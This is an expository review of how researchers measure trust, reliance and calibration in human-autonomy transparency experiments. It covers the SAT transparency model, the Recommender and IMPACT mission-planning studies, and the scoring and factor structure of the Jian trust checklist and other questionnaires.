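# Measuring trust calibration and reliance in human-autonomy transparency experiments

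## What trust, reliance and calibration mean in a transparency experiment

In human-autonomy transparency experiments, people work with an automated agent, such as software that recommends which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Researchers vary how much the agent's display explains and measure whether people trust the agent and act on its advice as much as its performance warrants. Most of the experiments simulate controlling military vehicles on a computer screen. Their terms come from earlier work on factory controllers, autopilots and alarms, and different papers use the same terms for different things.

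The trials in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) are typical of transparency experiments. Each of the 131 participants, all undergraduates, completed 200 missions, and for each mission had to pick the better of two uncrewed vehicles. A map showed both vehicles and their paths to the search area. Each vehicle had three numbers: how long it would take to arrive, how easily outsiders could discover it, and how much fuel it would burn. Percentage weights showed how important each number was for that mission, and symbols on the map marked conditions, such as rain, that would raise or lower one of the numbers. A decision aid called the Recommender offered one vehicle as Plan A. The participant had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle, Plan B, and then saw whether the Recommender's advice and their own choice had been correct.

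Reliability is the share of occasions on which the agent's advice is correct. The researchers fixed it here at 75%, so Plan A was the worse vehicle on one mission in four. Reliance is acting on the advice, here by choosing Plan A. Trust is an attitude, which the researchers measured by having participants rate six statements from 1 to 5 after each block of 100 missions. Transparency is how much the display shows of the agent's goals, its reasoning and the outcomes it expects, with their uncertainty. One block used a low-transparency display, which showed little more than how heavily the Recommender weighted each of the three numbers. The display in the other block also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each number, and bar graphs of the calculation with a symbol for every condition it included. When the calculation left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map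 but not above the bar, so a participant who compared the two could catch the mistake.

Many experiments label their displays by the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues set out the model for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, how likely success is and how uncertain those predictions are. A display can skip a level. For example, an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its likely result. Condition labels list the information on the screen. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a study of a simulated robotic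 pack mule that compared SAT 1, SAT 1+2, SAT 1+2+3 and SAT 1+2+3+U, where U stands for uncertainty, which the researchers had separated from level 3. The Recommender's two displays correspond roughly to SAT 1 and SAT 1+2+3.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A participant who could work out the better vehicle with certainty would not need to trust the Recommender, and a participant with nothing to lose would have no reason to care. Uncertainty is easy to create in a laboratory, but vulnerability is harder. The students in the Recommender study could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance, and other researchers have threatened simulated convoys with simulated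 explosives. How far a small bonus or a threat to a simulated truck makes anyone vulnerable is debatable, and that doubt applies to every trust rating collected in such studies.

Lee and See separate trust from reliance using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance independently of trust. In Lee and See's phrase, trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". If a participant has three seconds left, has not finished comparing the vehicles and clicks on Plan A, that click counts as reliance whatever they think of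 the Recommender.

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, describe another tradition that distinguishes trust from reliance by saying that people rely on inanimate objects and trust only what they believe has intentions. In this view, people feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise but only disappointed when a shelf breaks. By that standard, many users of a planning aid would never trust it. Wischnewski and colleagues nevertheless adopt Lee and See's definition for their survey. It is also the definition that fits the questionnaires in this field, which have far more items about confidence and dependability than about betrayal.

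Research on alarms uses "reliance" more narrowly. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is holding back when it is silent. The distinction is useful because false alarms and misses should, in principle, each damage only one of these responses. Frequent false alarms should make people slower to comply, while frequent misses should lead them to stop relying on the silence and watch the instruments themselves.

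In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right on 60% of trials, one producing only false alarms and the other only misses. The students whose alarm gave false alarms could depend on its silence, because it never missed a failure, and they had been told which kind of error to expect. Yet when it stayed silent, they tracked the target significantly worse than students with the perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues infer that they were still watching the gauge. False alarms had damaged both reliance and compliance, while misses seemed to damage only reliance. Each group had only about eight students, but earlier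 experiments with simulated drones had pointed the same way.

In a recommendation task, the agent is never silent. The Recommender proposes a plan on every mission, so accepting it would count as compliance in Meyer's terms, though papers on transparency call it either compliance or reliance. Chen and colleagues propose a different distinction, in which reliance depends on how many sources a person consults and compliance on whether they adopt the agent's suggestion. Under that scheme, someone who looks only at the agent's display and then ignores its plan has high reliance and low compliance. Few experiments need so fine a distinction, and in most of them reliance broadly means acting on the agent's output.

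### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the automation's capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust on the diagonal matches capability; above the line is overtrust, and below it is distrust. Their second term, resolution, is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If one group works with an agent that is right 60% of the time, another works with an agent that is right 95% of the time, and both give nearly the same middling trust rating, their trust has poor resolution. Their third term, specificity, is whether trust attaches to particular functions. For example, an operator might have good reason to trust the Recommender's fuel estimates and to doubt its handling of weather.

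Plotting data on the graph of trust against reliability is hard because reliability is a percentage and trust is an average of questionnaire answers. Nothing in the questionnaire establishes which answer corresponds to 75% reliability, so a researcher needs a rule for comparing the two before calling anyone overtrusting.

A rise in trust also does not show that calibration has improved. Chen and colleagues explicitly do not expect more transparency to produce more trust. If a display reveals that the agent is unreliable, people who understand it should trust the agent less. For their survey, Wischnewski and colleagues went through more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. They excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether a change in trust was appropriate without some information about the system's ability. This standard is demanding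 but right, because an explanation that makes people like a bad adviser is badly designed.

Misuse and disuse are two ways reliance can go wrong. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. They defined disuse as neglecting or underusing automation, and attributed much of it to false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

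In their broader sense, misuse and disuse are patterns of behaviour over hours or months. Experimenters have narrowed the terms to fit a single trial, where misuse means following wrong advice and disuse means refusing correct advice. The narrower definitions let experimenters count instances, but they no longer imply a settled habit or fault. A participant who studies the display carefully and makes a reasonable judgement can still commit misuse.

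### The four outcomes of a trial

When advice is either right or wrong and a person either accepts or refuses it, each trial has one of four outcomes. Papers name these outcomes differently, partly because some borrow terms from signal detection theory, a method for scoring how well an observer distinguishes a signal from noise. Here the "signal" is the agent being right.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
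|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | **Correct acceptance** (hit, proper use, appropriate compliance) | **Misuse** (incorrect acceptance, false alarm, inappropriate compliance) |
| **Person refuses** | **Disuse** (incorrect rejection, miss, inappropriate noncompliance) | **Correct rejection** (proper disuse, appropriate noncompliance) |

Two of the alternative names are easy to misread. "Proper disuse" is a success, although disuse alone is an error. A "false alarm" in this table means that the person wrongly accepted bad advice, whereas in the alarm studies it means that the machine made a mistake. Chen and colleagues also list an outcome that does not fit in the table, in which the agent is wrong and the person overrides it with another wrong answer. This can happen when an operator edits a route or writes a new plan, but not in the Recommender's task, because one of the two vehicles is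 always the right choice.

Their version of the table also assigns a state of trust to each outcome: calibrated trust for the two correct ones, overtrust for misuse, and distrust for disuse. But a single choice isn't enough to identify a state of trust. Over 100 missions with the Recommender, somebody who accepted every recommendation without looking at the display would be classed as having calibrated trust 75 times and overtrust 25 times, even though their attitude never changed.

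The table also shows why the agreement rate, the share of all recommendations that a person follows, is a weak guide to how well they use the agent. Two imaginary participants might each accept 75 recommendations out of 100. One accepts exactly the 75 that are right and refuses the 25 that are wrong. The other chooses which 75 to accept at random, and so has on average about 56 correct acceptances, 19 cases of misuse, 19 of disuse and 6 correct rejections. Both agreement rates match the agent's 75% reliability, but the first participant makes no mistakes and the second is wrong on more than a third of missions. To tell them apart, a researcher has to report responses to right advice separately from responses to wrong advice.

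### What researchers measure

Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed how experimenters try to get at trust, and sorted the methods into sixteen kinds of self-report, nine kinds of behaviour and four kinds of physiological signal. Those that matter most for transparency experiments are these:

| Measure | What researchers record | What they take it to show |
|---|---|---|
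| Self-report | Answers to a questionnaire or a single rating | The attitude of trust, or beliefs about how capable and dependable the agent is |
| Agreement | The share of recommendations or alerts that a person follows | More agreement means more trust |
| Decision time | How long a person takes to accept or refuse advice | A fast decision means trust; a slow one means the person is weighing the advice |
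| Response time | How long a person takes to react to an event in a task that the automation handles | A slow reaction means trust, because the person had stopped standing ready |
| Verification | Whether a person checks the advice against other information | Checking means distrust |
| Intervention | Whether a person takes control back from the automation | Distrust strong enough to overcome a reluctance to switch |
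| Delegation | Whether a person hands over a task they could do themselves | Strong trust |
| Physiological signals | Eye movements, sweating, heart rate, brain activity | Frequent glances at the automation's work mean low trust; less stress may mean more trust; brain signals may track the attitude directly |

The table doesn't show how uneven the methods are. Eye tracking is fairly well established, but Kohn and colleagues advise against using sweat or heart rate as a main measure and regard brain recordings as largely experimental for this purpose. The most common questionnaire with a published source is the 12-item Jian checklist, but researchers' own scales, which often consist of a single question, outnumber it.

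The two timing measures also relate to trust in opposite ways. Someone who approves a plan quickly seems trusting, and so does someone who is slow to notice that the automation needs help. Evidence for the second inference is mixed. The problem with the first is that a display with more text and graphs takes longer to read, so a person may decide more slowly even if their trust has not changed.

Kohn and colleagues explain what each measure captures using a model of trust between people in organisations, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. In that model, a person first judges whether the other party is trustworthy, based on its ability, good will and principles. That judgement and the person's general readiness to trust together produce trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable. The person then weighs this willingness against the risk they see in the situation. If trust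 outweighs risk, they act, which Mayer and colleagues call "risk-taking in relationship". The result affects the person's next judgement of trustworthiness.

Kohn and colleagues place all the behavioural measures, including agreement and delegation, at the stage of risk-taking. In their view, these behaviours follow from trust and do not strictly measure it. The same trust can lead to different acts when the risk changes, and people rely more on themselves when they think the stakes are high. High workload can have the opposite effect and make people accept advice they doubt. People can also take risks without trust, as a bet. A participant who notices that Plan A wins about three times in four could accept it on every mission to collect the bonus. Their records would look the same as those of someone who fully trusted the Recommender.

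Self-report has some of the same difficulty. Many questionnaire items are about whether a system is reliable or competent, and in Mayer's model those are judgements of trustworthiness, which come before trust. A questionnaire total may therefore mix the attitude with the beliefs behind it. It is still closer to the attitude than a click on Plan A is, and Kohn and colleagues recommend that researchers pair any behavioural measure with self-report and confirm that the two correlate. Few studies do this. A weak correlation would also be hard to interpret, because Mayer's model places perceived risk between the attitude and the act, so the two measures could correlate weakly even if both worked properly.

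## The Jian checklist and other trust questionnaires

The Jian checklist is the most common published questionnaire on trust in automation. It consists of 12 statements about a system, and a person rates each one from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". Researchers also call the checklist the Trust in Automation Scale or the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, and abbreviate it to TIA, TIAS or TPA. They disagree about how to add up the answers, and the method they choose can change the result of a transparency experiment.

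### From word lists to 12 statements

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, describes three studies of how people use words about trust. The researchers wanted to replace questionnaires that others had written from their own theories of trust. A journal version followed in 2000.

The researchers first collected 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English then wrote down what they understood by trust and distrust, and judged whether each word had anything to do with trust. The researchers added new words from the students' descriptions and dropped most of the words that seemed irrelevant or ambiguous, which left 96.

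Next, 120 students rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. Some considered trust between people, some trust in automated systems, and some trust in general. Across the words, one group's average ratings for trust had a correlation of about −.95 with another group's average ratings for distrust, meaning that words rated close to trust were generally rated far from distrust. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension and that a single questionnaire can therefore cover both.

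That correlation concerns the meanings of words, and shows that "honesty" is about as close to trust as it is far from distrust. No participant rated both trust and distrust, and none rated a system they had used. The result therefore doesn't show whether someone working with a particular agent can feel confident in its advice and wary of it at the same time.

In the last study, the researchers kept 30 words, half of them positive and half negative. Thirty more participants rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs, but only ten of them were asked to think of automated systems. A cluster analysis used these ratings to sort the words into 12 groups of similar words, and the researchers wrote one statement for each group. "Cruel" and "harm" became "The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome". A larger group, which included "honesty", "reliability", "friendship" and "love",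 became "The system is reliable". "Familiarity" was in a group by itself and became "I am familiar with the system".

Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales (2025) point out that the researchers never explained how they turned words into statements, and may not have tested the statements. The reviewers also noticed that the word groups behind the checklist seem to match those for trust between people. The 1998 report supports the second point. It lists the words beside the 12 statements in the same order as in its diagram for trust between people, and in a different order from its diagram for trust in machines. Either someone swapped the labels or the automation checklist was based on judgements about trust between people.

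Jian and colleagues called their scale "proposed" and suggested validating it by making a system gradually worse and checking whether people rely on it less and rate it lower. This test assumes that trust and reliance rise and fall together, which transparency experiments often put in doubt.

### Adding up the answers

Because the 2000 paper treats distrust as the opposite of trust, it directs researchers to reverse the five distrust answers before combining them with the rest. Reversing means subtracting the answer from 8, so a 2 for "deceptive" becomes a 6 and a 7 becomes a 1. If D is a person's average answer to the five distrust statements and T is their average answer to the seven trust statements, their overall score is:

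(5 × (8 − D) + 7 × T) ÷ 12

Suppose a participant in the Recommender study from the previous section had filled in the checklist, giving 5 to every trust statement and 2 to every distrust statement. The five distrust answers, once reversed, add up to 30 and the seven trust answers to 35, so the overall score is 65 ÷ 12, or about 5.4. A second participant who gave 6 to every trust statement, and three 3s and two 4s to the distrust statements, would also total 65. The overall score therefore doesn't distinguish a moderately confident participant with few suspicions from a very confident one with more suspicions.

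A low score is ambiguous too. Someone who has barely used an agent might answer "not at all" to everything because they have no reason to trust or distrust it. Their score would be 3.5, just under the midpoint of 4. An experienced user with mixed feelings about the agent could get the same score.

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving the distrust answers as they are and reporting separate averages for trust and distrust. The right choice depends on whether the 12 statements measure one attitude or two.

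### Early tests of the checklist

Factor analysis is the usual way to test whether the checklist's 12 statements measure a single attitude or treat trust and distrust as separate ones. It starts from the correlations between people's answers to different statements. If a single attitude lies behind all 12, one underlying score, or factor, should account for most of those correlations. If answers to the distrust statements correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to the trust statements, explaining the correlations will require a second factor.

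Spain, Bustamante and Bliss ran this analysis in 2008. Sixty students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and completed the checklist after each of three trials. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) reports that two distinct but correlated factors, trust and distrust, best explained the answers. The statement about familiarity fitted poorly, which makes sense because a person can be very familiar with a system that they know to be bad.

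Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, tested whether the checklist itself biases people's answers and found that the original version skews towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports whose researchers had used it unaltered. The skew does little harm to a comparison of two displays if it raises both scores by the same amount. It matters more for trust calibration, where a researcher wants to know whether trust is too high, because part of a group's average of 5 out of 7, for example, may come from the checklist. The five distrust statements always come first, so their order is one possible source of bias, and researchers can easily vary it.

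### The Army's re-analysis of a transparency experiment

Wright and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, re-examined the number of factors using data from six of the laboratory's studies. In all six, people worked with an agent to identify targets in a simulated environment while supervising a vehicle that drove through it. After removing incomplete and careless answers, the researchers had 503 forms from 91 people. They analysed all 503, then only each person's first form, in case people who had filled in many forms were dominating the result.

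Both analyses produced two factors. With the distrust answers reversed, the factors correlated at .56 across all forms and .69 across first forms, so people who were more trusting tended to be less distrustful. Familiarity was again the weakest item. Several of the trust statements were nearly interchangeable. For example, answers to "dependable" and "reliable" correlated at .90, and Wright and colleagues suggest that a shorter questionnaire might work as well.

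To remove careless answers, they discarded a form as contradictory if a person had given the same number to at least three of the five distrust statements and at least four of the seven trust statements. This rule surely caught some people who were not reading, but it may also have removed people with mixed feelings, who might mark 5 for most statements of both kinds. Mixed feelings are the clearest sign that trust and distrust are separate, so two factors emerged even though the rule probably made trust and distrust look more like opposites than they were.

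In the second half of the report, which is more directly about transparency, Wright and colleagues examine one of the six studies. In that study, 20 people worked with an agent that helped them identify threats among simulated people. Each participant completed four scenarios of about 16 minutes, with a different display in each, and filled in the checklist after each one. The table gives the average answers and the overall scores calculated from them with the formula above.

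| Display | Trust (7 statements) | Distrust (5 statements) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives no reasons | 4.67 | 2.42 | 5.05 |
| The agent shows its reasons | 4.97 | 2.23 | 5.30 |
| The agent also shows what it inferred from the participant's input | 5.16 | 2.14 | 5.45 |
| The agent shows its reasons and the participant fills in any that are missing | 4.50 | 2.55 | 4.90 |

The display's effect on the overall trust score fell just short of statistical significance (p = .051). Trust did not differ significantly among the first three displays, but it was significantly lower when participants had to fill in missing reasons than with either of the other two displays that showed the agent's reasons. A researcher with only this score would conclude that making people complete the agent's reasoning reduces trust.

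Scoring trust and distrust separately weakened that conclusion. The drop in trust between the third and fourth displays was now only marginally significant (p < .06), and distrust did not change significantly between any of the displays. However, a significant interaction showed that the gap between trust and distrust varied across displays. Wright and colleagues take this as a reason to keep the two scores separate.

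The interaction only weakly supports that advice. The overall score is almost exactly the gap between trust and distrust, because reversing the distrust answers and adding them amounts to subtracting distrust from trust. The same interaction would appear if distrust were the exact opposite of trust, and in the table distrust always moves in the opposite direction to trust. The split may have made the result less clear mainly because an average of five or seven answers is noisier than an average of 12, which matters with only 20 participants.

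Wright and colleagues have better evidence from a question participants answered during the scenarios about how many errors the agent was making. Those who thought it made more errors gave lower trust ratings with all four displays, but significantly higher distrust ratings with only one. Again, 20 people are too few to settle much, but the pattern makes sense because several of the distrust statements are about bad intentions. Few people would call a planning aid "underhanded" because it failed to account for rain. Researchers who want to compare trust with an agent's real reliability therefore have some reason to use the seven trust statements and leave out the five distrust statements.

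### Larger validations with AI systems

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the checklist so far, with 1,485 participants recruited online in the United States. Each participant watched two videos, one of an automated vehicle and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The failing vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants completed the checklist after each video, with "AI" in place of "system".

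On the checklist, average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and 4.10 for the good vehicle and 2.06 for the bad one. Distrust was higher for the bad systems, at 4.81 versus 2.31 for the chatbots and 4.95 versus 2.90 for the vehicles. These effects are large, but they come from blatant failures. Transparency experiments usually compare two displays of the same agent, and a questionnaire that distinguishes a safe car from a dangerous one might still not detect the effect of adding a bar graph to a display.

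Scharowski and colleagues then compared a one-factor model of the answers with a two-factor model. The comparative fit index, which researchers want to be at least .95, was .887 for one factor and .952 for two. The root mean square error of approximation, which they want to be below .06, was .157 for one factor and .103 for two. The two-factor model was therefore clearly better, but its fit was still not good. Trust and distrust correlated at −.70. Trust was more closely related than distrust to positive feelings, and distrust was more closely related to negative feelings. The researchers strongly advise against combining all 12 answers into one score, and against reverse-scoring the distrust answers at all.

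*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, dropped two statements, the one about familiarity and "I am wary of the system", and tested the remaining ten separately for each of the four videos. The two-factor model fitted reasonably well only for the failing chatbot. It fitted the whole data set better because the data pooled good systems with bad ones. In most transparency experiments, every participant works with one agent of fixed reliability, which is closer to a single video than to the pooled data. Researchers who use the two-factor scoring should therefore check that it fits their own participants' responses.

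The 2025 version kept all 12 statements, including the "wary" item, which is awkward in a study of calibration. A person whose agent is wrong a quarter of the time should be somewhat wary of it, but under the original scoring that wariness lowers their trust score.

McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, ran four studies and reached a different recommendation. In the first two, each with 270 people, participants read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant that helps choose a phone plan. One study varied whether the application seemed good or bad at its job, and the other varied whether it seemed honest or dishonest. For every application, the better version's overall score on the checklist was much higher. The overall score also predicted whether people said they would use the application, even after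 controlling for age, education, gender and a general tendency to trust people or machines. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intending to use an imaginary product is very different from relying on a real one.

They too found two correlated factors, with "wary" related to both, but they kept the overall score for two reasons. One was its high internal consistency (.94 out of a maximum of 1), meaning that people's answers to the different statements agreed closely. This argument is weaker than it looks, because two correlated factors with several statements each will also produce a high value. The stronger reason was that the second factor might be an artefact of wording. All the distrust statements are negative, and some people respond differently to negative statements because they misread them or tend to agree with any statement. Their answers to the negative statements would then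 correlate even if distrust were nothing more than low trust.

### Why researchers still disagree

Jian and colleagues inferred one dimension from the meanings of words, but the studies that ran factor analyses on people's ratings of systems all found two factors. The disagreement is mainly about whether the second factor reflects distrust or negative wording. Scharowski and colleagues concede that wording could explain it, but they defend separating distrust from trust on theoretical grounds. They argue that distrust is more than an absence of trust, and that someone can trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust its scientific references.

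The checklist cannot show whether trust and distrust are separate or only appear so because of wording, since all its distrust items are negative and all its trust items are positive. Adding negatively worded trust items, such as "The system is unreliable", could help. If answers to that item grouped with the distrust items, even though it only negates a trust item, wording would be the likely cause. Until someone runs such a test, the safest practice is to report separate trust and distrust scores, along with the overall score for comparison with older experiments.

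In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) used data from earlier experiments to compare the Jian checklist with a scale that Chancey and colleagues published in 2017. A multilevel analysis separates differences between people from changes within each person, so it suits studies in which the same people fill in a form several times. The Jian checklist again had separate factors for trust and distrust. Chancey's scale had three, which follow Lee and See's account of what people base trust on: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it).

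Yamani and colleagues found that the two scales were only weakly related, although both are supposed to measure trust in automation. Two transparency experiments could therefore get opposite results for "trust" because their researchers chose different questionnaires. Of these factors, Chancey's process factor is the closest to what a transparent display is meant to change. The Jian checklist has no similar factor, so someone who comes to understand an agent's reasoning much better can't record that on it, except perhaps under "familiar".

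### Changed wording and new kinds of agent

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that in more than half of publications on trust in AI, researchers change the wording of the questionnaire they use, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". They made a similar change themselves, as did McGrath and colleagues. Such changes can matter because people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called, yet researchers rarely check that the altered version still works. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025), a review of the Jian checklist, also warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated questionnaire by altering its components. Dropping statements or shortening the answer scale makes averages from different papers hard to compare. A paper should therefore give the exact statements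 and the scoring rule along with the average.

Another concern is that agents have changed since the Jian checklist was written. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) starts from the premise that existing questionnaires are about trust in either people or conventional automation, and may miss what happens when an autonomous agent joins a team. The Jian checklist has no statement about whether an agent shares information at the right moment or adjusts to what its human partner is doing. This omission hardly matters in experiments like the Recommender study, where the agent only proposes one of two plans, but it matters more in Wright and colleagues' studies, where the agents took input from the people they worked with.

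### Shorter questionnaires

Answering the Jian checklist's twelve statements takes time, interrupts the task, and may change how people think about the agent. Researchers therefore tend to give the checklist only at the end of a block, so they get very few trust ratings from each person.

McGrath and colleagues made a three-item version to avoid this problem. They assessed how well each of the 12 statements agreed with the rest and predicted intentions, and kept the ones about confidence in the system, its reliability and being able to trust it. They tested the short form on 182 people who read about an assistant that did its job well or badly, and on another 180 who read about one that was honest or dishonest. In each study, some participants got the full checklist and others the short form. Scores on both versions differed between the contrasting descriptions, and both versions predicted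 intentions to use the assistant about equally well. The short form is quick enough to repeat during a task. It has no distrust statements, so it avoids the argument about how to combine trust with distrust, but it cannot detect when a person is both confident and suspicious.

The six statements in the Recommender study come from a scale that Stephanie Merritt published in 2011. They cover whether an aid is competent, dependable and consistent, and whether the person trusts it and has confidence in its advice. These topics suit an agent that only gives advice, and they are close to the kind of reliability that experimenters control. But all six statements are positive, so a participant who tends to agree with everything will get a high trust score. Scharowski and colleagues cite the scale as an example of a questionnaire that a researcher developed for their own study, and they warn that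 such questionnaires often lack thorough validation. Merritt and colleagues published another six-item scale in 2013, which measures a general tendency to trust machines, so a paper that mentions only "Merritt's six items" could mean either scale.

Military testers have their own questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses developed it because people in defence had been judging trust by watching whether operators relied on a system. Porter and Fealing (2022) present it on the institute's behalf in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*. It has nine statements, one group about how well a person understands the system and the other about how well the system performs.

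The understanding statements are useful in a transparency experiment because they show whether a display helped operators understand the system. They also make the total score misleading. Suppose a new display reveals that an agent ignores the weather. Operators should then rate their understanding higher and the agent's performance lower, and the total might not change. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the display had no effect, even though it had worked as intended. Researchers using TOAST should report the understanding and performance scores separately.

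### Single ratings

Many researchers use just one question, such as how much a person trusts the agent on a scale from 1 to 7. It takes a few seconds to answer, so they can repeat it after every mission and see how trust changes when the agent makes a mistake. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared a single rating with two validated questionnaires in a simulated COVID-19 triage task and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. Hartzler, a research scientist at the defence contractor CAE USA, tested a trust rating that people gave while they worked and found that behaviour typical of high trust was more common when people said their trust was high.

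The Army's data make the result from the triage task less surprising. If answers to "dependable", "reliable" and "I can trust the system" are nearly interchangeable, one of them will detect most of what the others do, at least when the agent fails conspicuously. A single question is weaker when an effect is small, because a careless answer determines the person's whole score, whereas it would barely change an average of 12 answers. Using several statements also lets a researcher check whether a person's answers agree with one another.

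With a single question, participants must also each decide what "trust" means. One might rate how often the agent is right, and another how safe they would feel if it were wrong. Scharowski and colleagues add that researchers tend to write their own question for each study, so a 5 in one paper has no clear relation to a 5 in another. Using a statement from the checklist, such as "I can trust the system", would at least make ratings easier to compare. McGrath and colleagues plan to test a single-item measure. One question may be the only practical choice for an experiment that needs a rating after every mission, but researchers can still give the full checklist at the end of each block and check whether the two sets of ratings agree.

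## The IMPACT mission-planning experiments: agreement with right and wrong advice

IMPACT was a US Department of Defense project on how one person can direct a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles with help from a planning agent. In *Humans and Autonomy*, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) describe its setting as a coastal military base, where the operator sends aircraft, ground vehicles and boats to deal with suspicious activity. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory built a simplified simulation of the system and had college students play the operator. They tested whether people would make better decisions and trust the agent more appropriately if its display explained more.

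### The task

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) reported the first experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Each participant completed 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. Before each mission, the participant monitored the vehicles and received four messages, two of which were relevant. A message might report on a patrol, the state of a vehicle or a change in what the commander wanted. The simulated commander then set an objective, and the agent proposed two plans. The agent always recommended plan A and offered plan B as a backup, and the participant had to choose one.

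Plan A was the right choice in five of every eight missions. In the other three, the agent was wrong because it lacked information that the participant had, such as the commander's latest wishes. Its explanations contained no errors, but they could not include the missing information, so participants had to compare them with the messages. Suppose a message says that the commander now cares more about wide coverage than a quick arrival. The participant can see that the agent's reasoning is out of date if the display shows that it chose plan A for speed, but has to guess at the reasoning if the display shows only vehicles and routes.

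*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, describes the three displays. The first (SAT 1) gave the plan without reasons. The second (SAT 1+2) added a text box and a chart with wedges of different sizes and colours to show how factors such as speed, coverage and vehicle capabilities affected the recommendation. The third (SAT 1+2+3) also showed what the agent was unsure about by making the relevant wedges and vehicle icons see-through and adding statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

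### Why the agreement rate had to be split

An operator who accepts plan A on every mission scores 100% for correct acceptance, 0% for correct rejection and 62.5% overall. Judged on correct acceptance alone, this operator would look perfect. The 62.5% is a useful baseline, because a participant who scores below it would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

The table gives the results of the first experiment. The figures for correct acceptance and correct rejection come from Bhaskara's review, and the other two columns follow from the 5:3 ratio of right to wrong recommendations.

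| Display | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Correct decisions overall | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only (SAT 1) | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% | about 64% |
| Plan and reasons (SAT 1+2) | 87% | 67% | about 80% | about 67% |
| Plan, reasons, projections and uncertainty (SAT 1+2+3) | 89% | 81% | about 86% | about 63% |

Between the barest display and the fullest, disuse fell from about 24% of right recommendations to 11%, and misuse fell from about 45% of wrong ones to 19%. The share of correct decisions rose by about 18 percentage points, but the agreement rate hardly changed, because the extra correct acceptances raised it and the extra correct rejections lowered it by nearly the same amount. A researcher who recorded only the agreement rate would have concluded that explaining the plans made no difference.

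Adding reasons significantly improved responses to both right and wrong advice. Adding uncertainty made no significant difference to correct acceptance, which was already high, but it raised correct rejection by another 14 points. Bhaskara suggests that the uncertainty encouraged participants to question the recommendation. They did not refuse more good plans, so the uncertainty seems to have done more than make them suspicious.

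The researchers used terms from signal detection theory, such as "correct rejection", but did not run its analysis, which would have measured participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from their tendency to accept advice. Even so, a greater readiness to accept plan A cannot alone explain the percentages, because it would have raised correct acceptance and lowered correct rejection, and both rose.

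Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations with each display, so one person's correct rejection rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The 14-point gain from adding uncertainty amounts to less than half a mission per participant. Averaging over a group can make a difference this small detectable, but three missions are far too few to identify a particular person as prone to misuse.

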